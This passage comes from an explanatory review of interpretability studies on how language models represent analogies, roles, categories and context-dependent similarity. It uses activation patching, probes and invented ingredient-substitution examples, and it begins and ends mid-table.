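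|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| house | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's best match. "House" is also nearest to "air", but "air" is nearer to "water", so "house" has no match. One of the two words is matched, so the score is 0.5. If the similarity between "house" and "lungs" rose to 0.65, those words would match too and the score would be 1. The score is higher when more words correspond one to one, as Gentner's theory of analogy requires.

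When a model chose correctly, the source story matched the analogous story better than the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the source matched the distractor better in most layers, but still matched the analogous story slightly better in the middle layers. The model may therefore have represented the right structure weakly, while the shared nouns had more influence on its answer. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen, a linear probe distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs about 83% of the time. These results are correlational, because Lee and colleagues did not change the alignment to test whether the model's choice would change.

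Ingredient substitution can mislead in the same way. A recipe may look like a good match for a familiar one because they share many ingredients, even if the ingredient being replaced has a different function in each.

### Heads that represent a role

The experiments on authors and capitals rely on facts from training. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed that influence by using random words in a fixed pattern. In an ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first:

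- lamp, river, lamp
- cloud, spoon, cloud
- tiger, brick, …

The answer is "tiger". If the examples followed an ABB pattern, such as "lamp, river, river", the answer would be "brick". "Lamp", "cloud" and "tiger" share only their position in the pattern, so they correspond purely by role. Llama3-70B completed 95% of such patterns after two examples.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that divide up the work:

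1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the words in an example. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" and record its position. The result represents role A and contains little information about lamps.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, attend to the third word of each complete example. Since role A came third both times, they predict that role A comes next.
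3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word with role A in the unfinished row and copy it, which gives "tiger".

A patching experiment supports this account. The shortened prompts below show how it works:

| Prompt | Pattern | Example | Unfinished row | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA | lamp, river, lamp | tiger, brick | tiger |
| 2 | ABB | river, lamp, lamp | brick, tiger | tiger |

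In both prompts the example ends with "lamp" and the answer is "tiger", but the final "lamp" has role A in prompt 1 and role B in prompt 2. The researchers copied the outputs of the early heads at that position from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If those outputs represent role B, the model should choose the word with role B in prompt 1, which is "brick". The patch pushed the model towards "brick". Neither prompt has "brick" as its original answer, so the patch can't have worked by copying the answer from prompt 2.

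Disabling any of the three groups of heads quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all of them were disabled. However, the roles were not completely abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter.

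The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of scores. This result and the finding that function vectors depend on the format of the question can both be true, because Yang and colleagues used only one format. A representation of "role A in this kind of list" would have passed their tests as well as a fully general one.

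### What makes these heads develop

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on similar patterns. To test whether the models represented roles, they averaged the hidden states at the third word of many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. Then, while the model read a new example, they subtracted one average from its hidden state and added the other. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed to the answer the opposite pattern would give.

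Varied training data raised the flip rate:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words, two patterns | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more, two patterns | close to 100% |

With only 200 examples, the models didn't learn to complete new patterns. In other cases they gave correct answers without using a general representation of roles. Li and Webb trained some models on data in which each word was always an A or always a B. These models were almost perfect on new rows of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. Models with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, though training for much longer eventually raised their flip rate.

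A similar shortcut is possible with ingredients. If honey is nearly always the replacement and sugar the original in the training text, a model could learn which word belongs in which position without learning what makes a replacement work.

The type of network mattered less than the data. A simple network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach its highest accuracy.

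The small models used symbol abstraction heads to identify the pattern, as Llama3-70B does, but they had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they kept the two words of the unfinished row in separate parts of the last token's hidden state. Depending on the pattern, later layers rotated that state so that the correct word ended up in the part that determines the output.

### Binding words to roles

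Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a mathematical form for representations of this kind. A hidden state combines "fillers", which are things such as words, with "roles", which are positions such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other binds the two together, and the hidden state is a transformed sum of these products:

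h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler, r is a role, ⊗ is the multiplication that binds them, and W and b fit the result to the model's hidden state. An invented example shows how this could represent "erythritol replaces sugar". Let erythritol be (1, 2) and sugar (3, 1), and let the role "replacement" be (1, 0) and the role "original" be (0, 1). Binding each word to its role and adding the results gives a small table:

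| | Replacement | Original |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 3 |
| Second number | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by (1, 0) recovers the first column, (1, 2), so the replacement is erythritol. "Sugar replaces erythritol" would have the same columns in the opposite order. A plain sum of the two word vectors would be (4, 3) for both statements, so it wouldn't show which one replaces the other, which matters when a substitution works only one way.

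On this account, two things play the same role when their vectors are bound to the same role vector. The account also explains why vector arithmetic, probing and patching work. Changing the subject of a sentence from "actor" to "linguist" adds the same difference, (linguist − actor) ⊗ subject, whatever the verb and object are, so analogies can be solved by adding and subtracting vectors. A probe for the subject performs the multiplication that recovers the filler bound to the subject role. Patching replaces one filler with another.

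Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of three embedding models and more than 60% in the hidden states of three language models. They then used the formula to calculate patches for a prompt in which the model had to name the subject of an earlier sentence. The calculated patches had almost the same effects as ordinary patches across layers and positions, with correlations above 0.999.

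The sentences all had the same three roles, which the researchers specified in advance, so it is not yet known how well the formula describes ordinary text. Binding also does not show whether a filler suits its role. "Salt replaces sugar" can be bound in the same way as "honey replaces sugar", and a model would need further information to reject the salt sentence. The account describes one structure at a time, while the functor account of analogy describes a mapping between two whole structures.

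### Swapping one concept for another

If a model applies relations to whatever concept is in a given role, replacing the concept should change every later step that depends on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in several Claude models. It uses the "Jacobian lens", which gives each word a vector based on how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's chance of producing that word, at that point or later in the text. The calculation resembles the one Hernandez and colleagues used for single relations, but averages over 1,000 varied texts.

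One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the hidden states and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computed the answer afterwards and that the "spider" vector did not already contain it.

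The same swap also worked for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. Country swaps worked best and number-word swaps worst, partly because the lens detected the number words only weakly in the original hidden states.

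The swap did not affect every task. After the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while a model was working on a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, evidently using other information about the language. An intervention on "honey" could likewise change a model's answers about honey without changing how it continues a recipe.

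### When a relation is encoded but not used

In their 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues compared concept vectors from correct and incorrect answers to open-ended questions. In some incorrect cases, the vector still represented the right relation. For example, the model had apparently represented the task as giving an antonym, but then produced the wrong word. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable, since a word can have several antonyms and the researchers accepted only one.

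Some attention heads can also lower the probability of the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied small Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples. One such rule labels a pair of numbers A if their sum is more than 7 and B otherwise. Some heads that responded to the examples raised the probability of the correct label, while others lowered it. Wang calls the first group writers and the second cancellers. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%.

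In that same case, removing both groups together left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, so a researcher who ran only that test might have concluded that the heads did nothing. The division also depended on the task, since one group of heads that acted as cancellers for a number rule helped the model give correct antonyms.

Encoding a relation and applying it are therefore separate steps, and a bad substitution can result from a failure in either. Suppose a model reads that honey replaces sugar as food for yeast, and then has to suggest a replacement for the sugar in another dough. If it suggests erythritol, it may have extracted only the relation "is another sweetener", or it may have extracted the right relation and failed to apply it. The method of Lee and colleagues could help distinguish these failures. A researcher could replace the honey example with one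 that had led to a correct answer elsewhere. If the model still suggested erythritol, the researcher could then patch the hidden state from that example into a later position.

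## How models come to extend a property from one thing to a similar thing

The interventions above examine models that have already finished training. Researchers can also control which facts a model learns and watch what it concludes from them. Several groups have used this approach to study one inference:

- A and B share some properties.
- B has a further property.
- So A probably has it too.

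Analogy is useful because it lets people extend a property from one thing to a similar thing. Someone who knows that honey and sugar are both sweet, and that sugar feeds yeast, can guess correctly that honey feeds yeast. The same guess about erythritol, which is also sweet, would be wrong. Overextension means applying a property or rule to things it doesn't fit, as when someone misjudges a drug's use from the ending of its name.

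### Why shared properties lead to similar representations

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Feature Resemblance* that training can lead a simplified transformer to extend a property from one thing to a similar thing. Their model has one attention layer and a linear layer that scores the possible answers. Each prompt contains only a thing and a relation, such as "honey" and "tastes", and the model has to give the answer, "sweet". In the training data, two things share one property, but only one of them appears with a second property. The test is whether the model gives the second property to the other thing.

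The proof assumes that the vectors for all things and relations start at right angles to each other, so no two things are similar before training. The vectors must also have many dimensions, and the starting weights and training steps must be small. Xu and colleagues train the attention layer first, then keep it fixed while they train the final layer.

When two things require the same answer, training pushes their vectors in the same direction. In this invented example, learning that honey and erythritol are sweet adds 3 to the last coordinate of each:

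| | Before training | After learning "sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| honey | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |
| erythritol | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) |

The cosine similarity between the vectors for honey and erythritol rises from 0 to 0.9. Suppose the model then learns that honey feeds yeast. It does this by adding honey's vector to its weights for the answer "feeds yeast", which become (1, 0, 3). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives honey a score of 10 and erythritol a score of 9. Erythritol scores almost as high as honey, although no training fact connected it with yeast. Xu and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the similarity approaches 1 and the model transfers every further property in the test.

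They count a transfer as a success whether or not the conclusion is true. In one of their examples, the model learns that pikas and finches have feathers and that pikas are birds, and should infer that finches are birds. The conclusion is true, but both statements about pikas are false, because a pika is a small mammal related to rabbits.

A better reason to think that honey feeds yeast is that honey contains glucose and glucose feeds yeast. The simplified model could follow chains like this only if its training data also linked the middle item to itself, as in "glucose is glucose". "Honey" and "glucose" then share the answer "glucose", so their vectors align. A GPT-2 model completed 99.7% of new chains with these extra facts and none without them. Aligned vectors can therefore support both a sound inference, through glucose, and a poor one, through sweetness.

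### Why the order of the facts matters

Suppose the model first learns that erythritol is sweet and honey feeds yeast, and only later that honey is sweet. At first the two ingredients share no answer, so their vectors stay at right angles. The model can then learn that honey is sweet by changing its final layer, without moving honey's vector. It then reproduces all three facts but doesn't infer that erythritol feeds yeast.

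The proof partly builds in this result, because the vectors can't move in the second stage. But Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 models with all layers free to change:

| Order of training | Similarity of the paired things | Properties transferred |
|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 0.995 | 100% |
| Shared property first | 0.80 | 100% |
| Further property first | 0.43 | 0.7% |

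They also further trained three pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on statements such as "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", then asked them to classify the chair. The models succeeded 33% to 53% of the time when they learned the sofa's category before the shared use, and 72% to 86% of the time with the other two orders.

These results are harder to interpret, because the models probably knew that chairs are furniture before the experiment. More similar representations also didn't always lead to more transfer. The Llama model succeeded more often when it learned the shared use first (86%) than when it learned everything together (73%), although its representations were slightly less similar. In the largest model, similarity between whole hidden states differed little between training orders, so the researchers compared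 only the strongest 20% of activations in part of the network.

### Accidental links spread too

A model can also extend a link that has no causal basis. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five pretrained models facts about invented people. Some facts had a real link, such as living in Paris and speaking French, while others had an accidental one, such as living in Paris and programming in Java. The models learned where everyone lived but were taught the second fact for only 20% of them. The researchers then tested whether the models would infer it for the rest.

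The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. Random ranking would put the expected answer at 4.5 on average. A model that had learned only what kind of answer to give, such as a language, would put it at about 2.

| Link | Average rank over five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.04 | 0.00–0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 1.87 | 0.19–4.55 |
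| Country and programming language | 1.24 | 0.15–3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 1.28 | 0.82–1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.61 | 0.17–1.28 |

In 17 of the 20 tests with accidental links, the average rank was below 2, so the models had usually learned something about the particular pairing. They could learn this from as few as four people per pairing.

Huang and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, the usual training method. Many settings of the weights can fit the same facts, and gradient descent tends towards those that reuse a few patterns. The researchers show this in a small attention model that uses two matrices in sequence to turn the input into an answer. This model extended the links. When they merged the two matrices into one, the model learned the facts but didn't extend the links, although it calculated its answers by the same formula.

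The paper describes the false conclusions as hallucinations, but they fitted the new facts. Everyone in the training data who lived in Paris and whose programming language was given used Java, and the models had no evidence that this was a coincidence. They did have evidence against linking Paris to the wrong spoken language, because ordinary text connects Paris with French, and the wrong link had the worst average rank. Existing knowledge may therefore limit how far a new link spreads.

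### Matching things by their relations

Two things can have corresponding roles without sharing any property. Suppose Ana is Ben's mother and Cleo's aunt, and Dora is Emil's mother and Fay's aunt. If Ana corresponds to Dora and Ben to Emil, then Cleo corresponds to Fay. Mathematicians call a map that preserves a whole structure of relations like this a functor.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to match items in one group with their counterparts in another. They assigned a relation to each ordered pair of invented items in the first group, then gave a second group of different items the same pattern of relations. The model learned the relations in both groups and most of the correspondences between them. A special token, f, placed after an item, signaled that the model should give its counterpart in the other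 group. The researchers also tested whether the model could chain two relations, as in identifying a grandmother by following two parent links.

The models first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain relations, and only later found counterparts that they hadn't seen in training. Before this last ability appeared, the embeddings of counterparts moved closer together. The researchers measured this with the Dirichlet energy:

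E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors for two items, and A_ij is 1 if the items are counterparts and 0 if they aren't. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. At the same time, the f token attended more to the item before it, and its own vector came to point from that item towards its counterpart. The model could then find the answer approximately by addition:

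counterpart ≈ item + f

The earlier proof against offsets doesn't rule this out, because f only has to lead from the first group to the second, not back.

The ability to find counterparts was more fragile than the ability to chain relations:

| Condition | Finding new counterparts |
|---|---|
| 100 kinds of relation | never appeared |
| 1,000 kinds of relation | appeared, then faded |
| 90% of correspondences left out of training | never appeared |
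| Many relations missing | failed, though chaining still worked |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | appeared sooner |
| Very strong penalty on large weights | never appeared, though chaining still worked |
| Vectors of 64 numbers | almost never appeared |
| Vectors of 128 or 256 numbers | appeared more often |
| Vectors of 512 numbers | became harder to learn |

Varied relations probably help because they give each item a more distinctive position. Deeper models also did badly at first, but a different learning rate fixed this. The default test was very small. Its 20 items form only ten correspondences, so holding out 10% leaves one to test per run, and the researchers averaged over three runs.

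Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in pretrained models by putting a miniature version of the task in a prompt. The prompt linked item 1 to item 2 by relation a and to item 3 by relation b, and linked item 6 to items 4 and 7 in the same ways. Given that 1 corresponds to 6, the counterpart of 3 is 7. Gemma-2-2B gave this answer a probability of 74%. The representations of counterparts moved closer together in the later layers, where the probability of the right answer rose, and Llama models showed the same pattern. But when the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked the items, Gemma's probability for 7 fell to 9%. They acknowledge that most of their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

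### How categories develop during pretraining

Psychologists use the term "property induction" for extending a new property from one thing to similar things. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones are more likely to believe the same of sparrows than of whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) studied how this tendency develops while a model learns from ordinary text. It used invented words so the models couldn't have already learned the answers.

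The researchers arranged eight invented things in a family tree with three levels of grouping. The closest pairs shared six properties, pairs in the same wider group shared four, and the rest shared two. Partway through the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, they added sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" to the usual text. The sentences never named the groups, so a model could discover them only from the shared properties.

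One member of a close pair, "bisder", also had a probe property that the training text never gave to the other member, "ruper". Each of the six things outside the pair had a control property of its own. The researchers compared how likely the model was to give ruper each of these properties:

induction advantage = log p(probe | ruper) − average log p(control | ruper)

If the model were only repeating familiar phrases, the probe property should have had no advantage over the control properties, which were just as frequent. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 0.7 would mean the probe property was about twice as likely as a typical control.

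Pythia-160M and OLMo-2-1B both extended the probe property to ruper more readily than they extended the control properties. This difference disappeared when the training text contained no shared properties. Grouping the eight things by the similarity of their hidden states recovered the tree exactly in OLMo and almost exactly in Pythia. An exact match is unlikely to be luck, because eight things can be arranged in a tree of this shape in 315 ways. The same method failed before the models were trained on the new sentences.

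The advantage was generally larger in models previously trained on more ordinary text. It was smaller in larger models trained on the same amount of new text, across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. Larger Pythia models also memorised individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues suggest gave them less need to learn the groups. If so, a large model trained on a few sentences about a rare sweetener might recall them accurately without treating the sweetener like others. But developers usually train larger models on more text, and the study didn't vary both together.

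The models forgot both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred training steps after the new sentences stopped. When the researchers moved the same words into different groups, the models lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that started fresh. After enough repetitions of sentences in the prompt that implied a different grouping, models with 1 billion parameters extended the probe property according to that grouping instead of the one learned in training.

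### Category members and things that resemble them

With real words, category membership and similarity can conflict. A penguin is a bird but not a typical one, and a bee has much in common with birds but isn't one. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) used such cases to study property inheritance, in which a property passes from a category to its members. They told four models that, for example, birds are "daxable", an invented property, and asked whether robins are too.

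Half of the 4,032 pairs contained a category and one of its members. The other half contained a category and something outside it, chosen to be either very similar or very dissimilar. One measure of similarity used word vectors, and the other used people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out.

With the measure based on people's judgments, the models answered 79% to 85% of the questions correctly. Their probability of saying "yes" also rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68). Those correlations partly reflect category membership, because the researchers represented each category by the average of its members. But similarity also mattered among members alone, since the models were more likely to extend the property to typical members than to untypical ones. The same was true of similar non-members compared with dissimilar ones, though the average probability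 of "yes" for non-members was usually below 50%.

The researchers then looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer, using a method called distributed alignment search. It learns to rotate the hidden state so that one part of it can be swapped between prompts. If that part represents category membership, copying it from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and chairs should change the answer from "no" to "yes". They tested the swaps on all kinds of pairs, then only on misleading ones, in which members had low similarity to the category and outsiders had high similarity:

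| Model | Swaps that worked, all pairs | Swaps that worked, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 67% |

With the word-vector measure, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle category membership with similarity. Part of the drop probably has a simpler cause, which is that copying a model's internal state also copies its errors, such as a wrong judgment that bees inherit a property from birds. A separate representation of membership could still exist elsewhere in the network.

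The models were also poor at distinguishing the direction of the inference. When the researchers reversed a question and asked whether birds are daxable because robins are, the models changed from "yes" to "no" in only 24% to 49% of cases. "Yes" is sometimes a reasonable answer, since people also generalise from robins to birds. But a model that ignored direction would struggle with one-way substitution. A differently worded prompt raised the lowest figure from 24% to 55%.

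An invented property such as "daxable" gives no clue about which similarities are relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people expect bears and whales to share anatomical features, but expect tigers and eagles to share ways of hunting. Whether one thing can substitute for another similarly depends on the purpose.

### What could teach a model where to stop

None of these experiments trained a model on clear exceptions and then tested whether it could recognise new ones:

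| Study | Evidence of a limit in training | Test of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | none | none |
| Huang and colleagues | only existing knowledge that contradicted some links | compared real and accidental links |
| Minegishi and colleagues | random changes to some relations, in one experiment | measured only how far transfer fell |
| Sobotka and colleagues | ruper never appeared with the probe property | compared near and distant things, without exceptions |
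| Rodriguez and colleagues | unknown, as the models learned from ordinary text | included similar things outside the category |

When Minegishi and colleagues made the two groups match less well, their model found fewer counterparts. The model may have been rejecting weak matches, or it may just have become worse at finding matches. The test couldn't distinguish these explanations because it had no cases in which the right response was to reject the correspondence. In the experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, the training text described ruper many times without mentioning the probe property. A model could treat this omission as evidence that ruper lacks the property, but the researchers didn't test this by varying how often ruper appeared.

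Explicit exceptions should help. In the invented example above, suppose the model also learns that erythritol doesn't feed yeast, by subtracting erythritol's vector from the weights for "feeds yeast". The weights change from (1, 0, 3) to (1, −1, 0), which gives honey a score of 1 and erythritol a score of −1. But the exception has also removed the effect of sweetness, so resembling honey no longer raises the score of a new sweetener such as maple syrup, which does feed yeast. To classify maple syrup correctly, the model would have to represent something that it shares with honey and erythritol lacks, such as sugars that yeast can use.

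Children learning English face a similar problem, with few explicit corrections. They hear both "the water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water", and have to learn that they can't turn "the baby laughed" into "Mom laughed the baby". One theory, called preemption, is that they learn this from hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" where the shorter form would have meant the same thing. Another, called entrenchment, is that every ordinary use of "laugh" counts as evidence against "Mom laughed the baby".

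Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested these theories in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* by training small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The models learned to prefer "made the baby laugh" to "laughed the baby", so they had somehow learned the limit from the text. For each of six verbs, the researchers then trained models on two altered versions of the text. One left out every sentence that used the verb in the "made the baby laugh" pattern, and the other left out the same number of the verb's other uses.

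Removing the "made" sentences lowered the probability of "laughed the baby", when it should have raised it if preemption worked verb by verb. Verbs such as "boil" appear in both patterns, so sentences like "made the baby laugh" may have led the models to treat "laugh" like "boil". When Wang and colleagues removed these sentences for every verb at once, they found some sign of preemption, but the effect was weak.

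Advice about substitutes could have the same unintended effect. A sentence such as "use erythritol instead of honey in this dessert" is meant to distinguish the two ingredients for one purpose, but it might teach a model that they are alike in general. Researchers could test this with invented ingredients by teaching a model that some pairs are interchangeable for one job but not another, and stating the property that explains the difference. They would then describe a new ingredient and see whether the model accepts it for the first job and rejects it for the second.

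## Experiments that change the context and watch the representation

Researchers can also keep a model's weights fixed, vary only the prompt, and measure whether the hidden states change. This directly tests whether the similarity between two things stays the same across prompts (fixed similarity) or depends on the prompt (context-shifted similarity).

Most of these experiments use ordered lists, such as the days of the week, instead of substitutes. With a list, a researcher can state a new order and calculate exactly how far apart any two items should be.

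### A week in a different order

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, told eight models that the normal order of the days no longer applied, and gave them a new one. They then asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" Suppose the new order is Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, and then Wednesday again. The shortest distance around the circle changes for many pairs:

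| Pair | Steps apart in the normal week | Steps apart in the new week |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1 | 3 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 2 | 1 |
| Wednesday and Friday | 2 | 1 |

For each day, David and Fomin took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, and averaged it over 36 versions of the question. They measured the distance between every two days and used RSA to compare these distances with both sets of steps. A score of 1 would mean that the model's distances ranked the pairs exactly as that order does, and a score near 0 would mean no relationship. The table gives averages over ten random orders:

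| Model | Match with the stated order | Match with the normal order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 |

In Gemma-31B, the stated order almost completely replaced the normal one. None of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven days fitted the hidden states better than the stated one. The effect also appeared when the prompt only mentioned a day or put it in a short story, so the question about steps didn't cause it.

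The smaller models did worse, but not uniformly. Qwen-9B kept the days of the week in their normal order, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the stated order. But the smallest Gemma model still clearly favoured the stated order, as did Qwen-9B when the list was the months of the year (+0.60 against +0.19). So size alone doesn't predict whether a model will rearrange a familiar list.

### From a circle to a tree

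A new order might only relabel the points on a circle that the model already has. To rule this out, David and Fomin arranged the same seven days as a family tree, with one day at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. Comparing the hidden states with each day's level in the tree gave a score of +0.67 in Gemma-31B and +0.68 in Qwen-27B, and the circle disappeared.

They also built trees from unrelated nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", which have no usual order to override. Words on the same level were close together, while parents and children were the farthest apart. The hidden states therefore grouped words by their corresponding roles. A prompt could likewise bring the representations of two ingredients closer together because they have the same role in different recipes, even if neither could replace the other.

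### The day's token and the end of the sentence

The result depends on which token the researcher measures. In Gemma-31B, the hidden state at the day's own token still followed the normal week, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. The rule came before the question in these prompts, so the model had already processed the rule when it reached the day. Fixed similarity therefore describes the day's token fairly well, while context-shifted similarity describes the end of the sentence. A researcher who compared "honey" and "sugar" only at their own tokens could wrongly conclude that the recipe had no effect.

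The hidden state at the end of the sentence may partly reflect where each day appeared in the list. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", then asked about one person. The hidden state at the end of the prompt depended mainly on whether the relevant fact came first, second, third or fourth, and hardly at all on the person's name. Zhou also computed the average difference in this state between questions about the first and second facts, then added it to the state for a question about the first fact in an unrelated list. The model then tended to answer with the second fact in that list. Across all such shifts between positions in lists of four facts, the model gave the intended fact 84% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

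David and Fomin listed the days in their new order, so position in the list could produce much of the same pattern. Position can't easily explain why the circle closes, because the first and last days are farthest apart in the list and adjacent only if the week repeats. In Gemma-31B, the distance between their representations was 2.1 times that between typical neighbours when the prompt gave only the list. It was 2.2 times when the prompt also named the two days together without relating them, and 1.1 times when it said that the first day follows the last. In Qwen-27B, the same statement reduced the ratio less, from 2.0 to 1.4.

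In another check, David and Fomin shuffled the sentences that defined a tree so that siblings no longer appeared together, and the scores for level changed by only 0.01. Shuffling the sentences that say which day follows which would be a similar test for the week.

### Whether the model uses the new arrangement

David and Fomin used activation patching to see what determines the model's answer. Suppose the prompt gives the invented order above and asks what comes one step after Wednesday, which is Monday. They replaced the hidden state at "Wednesday" with the one for "Thursday". If the model applies the stated order to the inserted day, it should answer "Tuesday". In a prompt with the normal week, the same replacement should give "Friday".

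Gemma-31B gave the expected answer every time in both kinds of prompt. Inserting a random vector of the same length changed the answer to the expected one only 14% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among seven days. Gemma-12B and Qwen-27B also passed in both kinds of prompt. The smallest Gemma model gave the answer expected from the inserted day 90% of the time under the stated order but never under the normal one.

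David and Fomin conclude that the model computes its answer from a map built in context instead of looking it up in a stored table. The experiment rules out a fixed table, because the same replacement led to different answers under different orders. But the model could also have found "Thursday" in the prompt's list and copied the next item, without using the circle. The researchers patched the day's token, whereas the circle appeared at the end of the sentence. They acknowledge that they haven't identified which part of the hidden state carries the effect.

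Another reason for doubt is that a model may be able to follow a stated order without a clear arrangement of the days. In Qwen-9B, 89% of patched answers followed the stated order at the best layer, but the hidden states at the end of the prompt matched that order at only +0.10. This evidence is weaker than the results from the larger models because the patching succeeded in early layers, where inserting the vector at the wrong token could also change the answer.

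### Examples in place of a rule

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, had found that the normal order of the week was harder to displace. They also put the days in a new circular order, but the model had to infer it from prompts containing many pairs of days that were neighbours on the new circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the normal order remained in the two directions along which the days' hidden states varied most, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

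With enough examples, the model's answers followed the new order anyway. The strongest pattern in the hidden states therefore didn't determine the answer.

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | David and Fomin | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt gives the order | a stated rule | pairs of neighbouring days |
| Main model | Gemma-31B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Token measured | end of the prompt | the days themselves |
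| Measure | RSA on the whole hidden state | the directions with the most variation |
| Stronger pattern | new order | normal order |

David and Fomin attribute the difference to the stated rule and to where they measured. Where they measured might be enough to explain it, since the day's token kept the normal order in their experiment too. The choice of model could also matter, because the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B failed to rearrange the week even with a stated rule. Testing one model with both kinds of prompt and measuring at both tokens would separate these explanations.

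Park and colleagues saw a more complete change with words that had no usual order. They placed random words on a circle, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides by layer 26. They then moved a word's hidden state to another word's place on such a circle by changing its two strongest coordinates. The model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. They concluded that the arrangement has some causal effect but doesn't fully explain the answers.

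### Similarity from appearing side by side

A simpler process could produce this kind of arrangement. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) examined another of Park and colleagues' tasks, in which the prompt is a random walk between neighbouring words on a grid. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average hidden state becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours.

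An invented example shows the effect. Three words are in a row, with "bird" between "apple" and "car", and start with unrelated vectors. Each then gains the average of its neighbours' vectors:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| car | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

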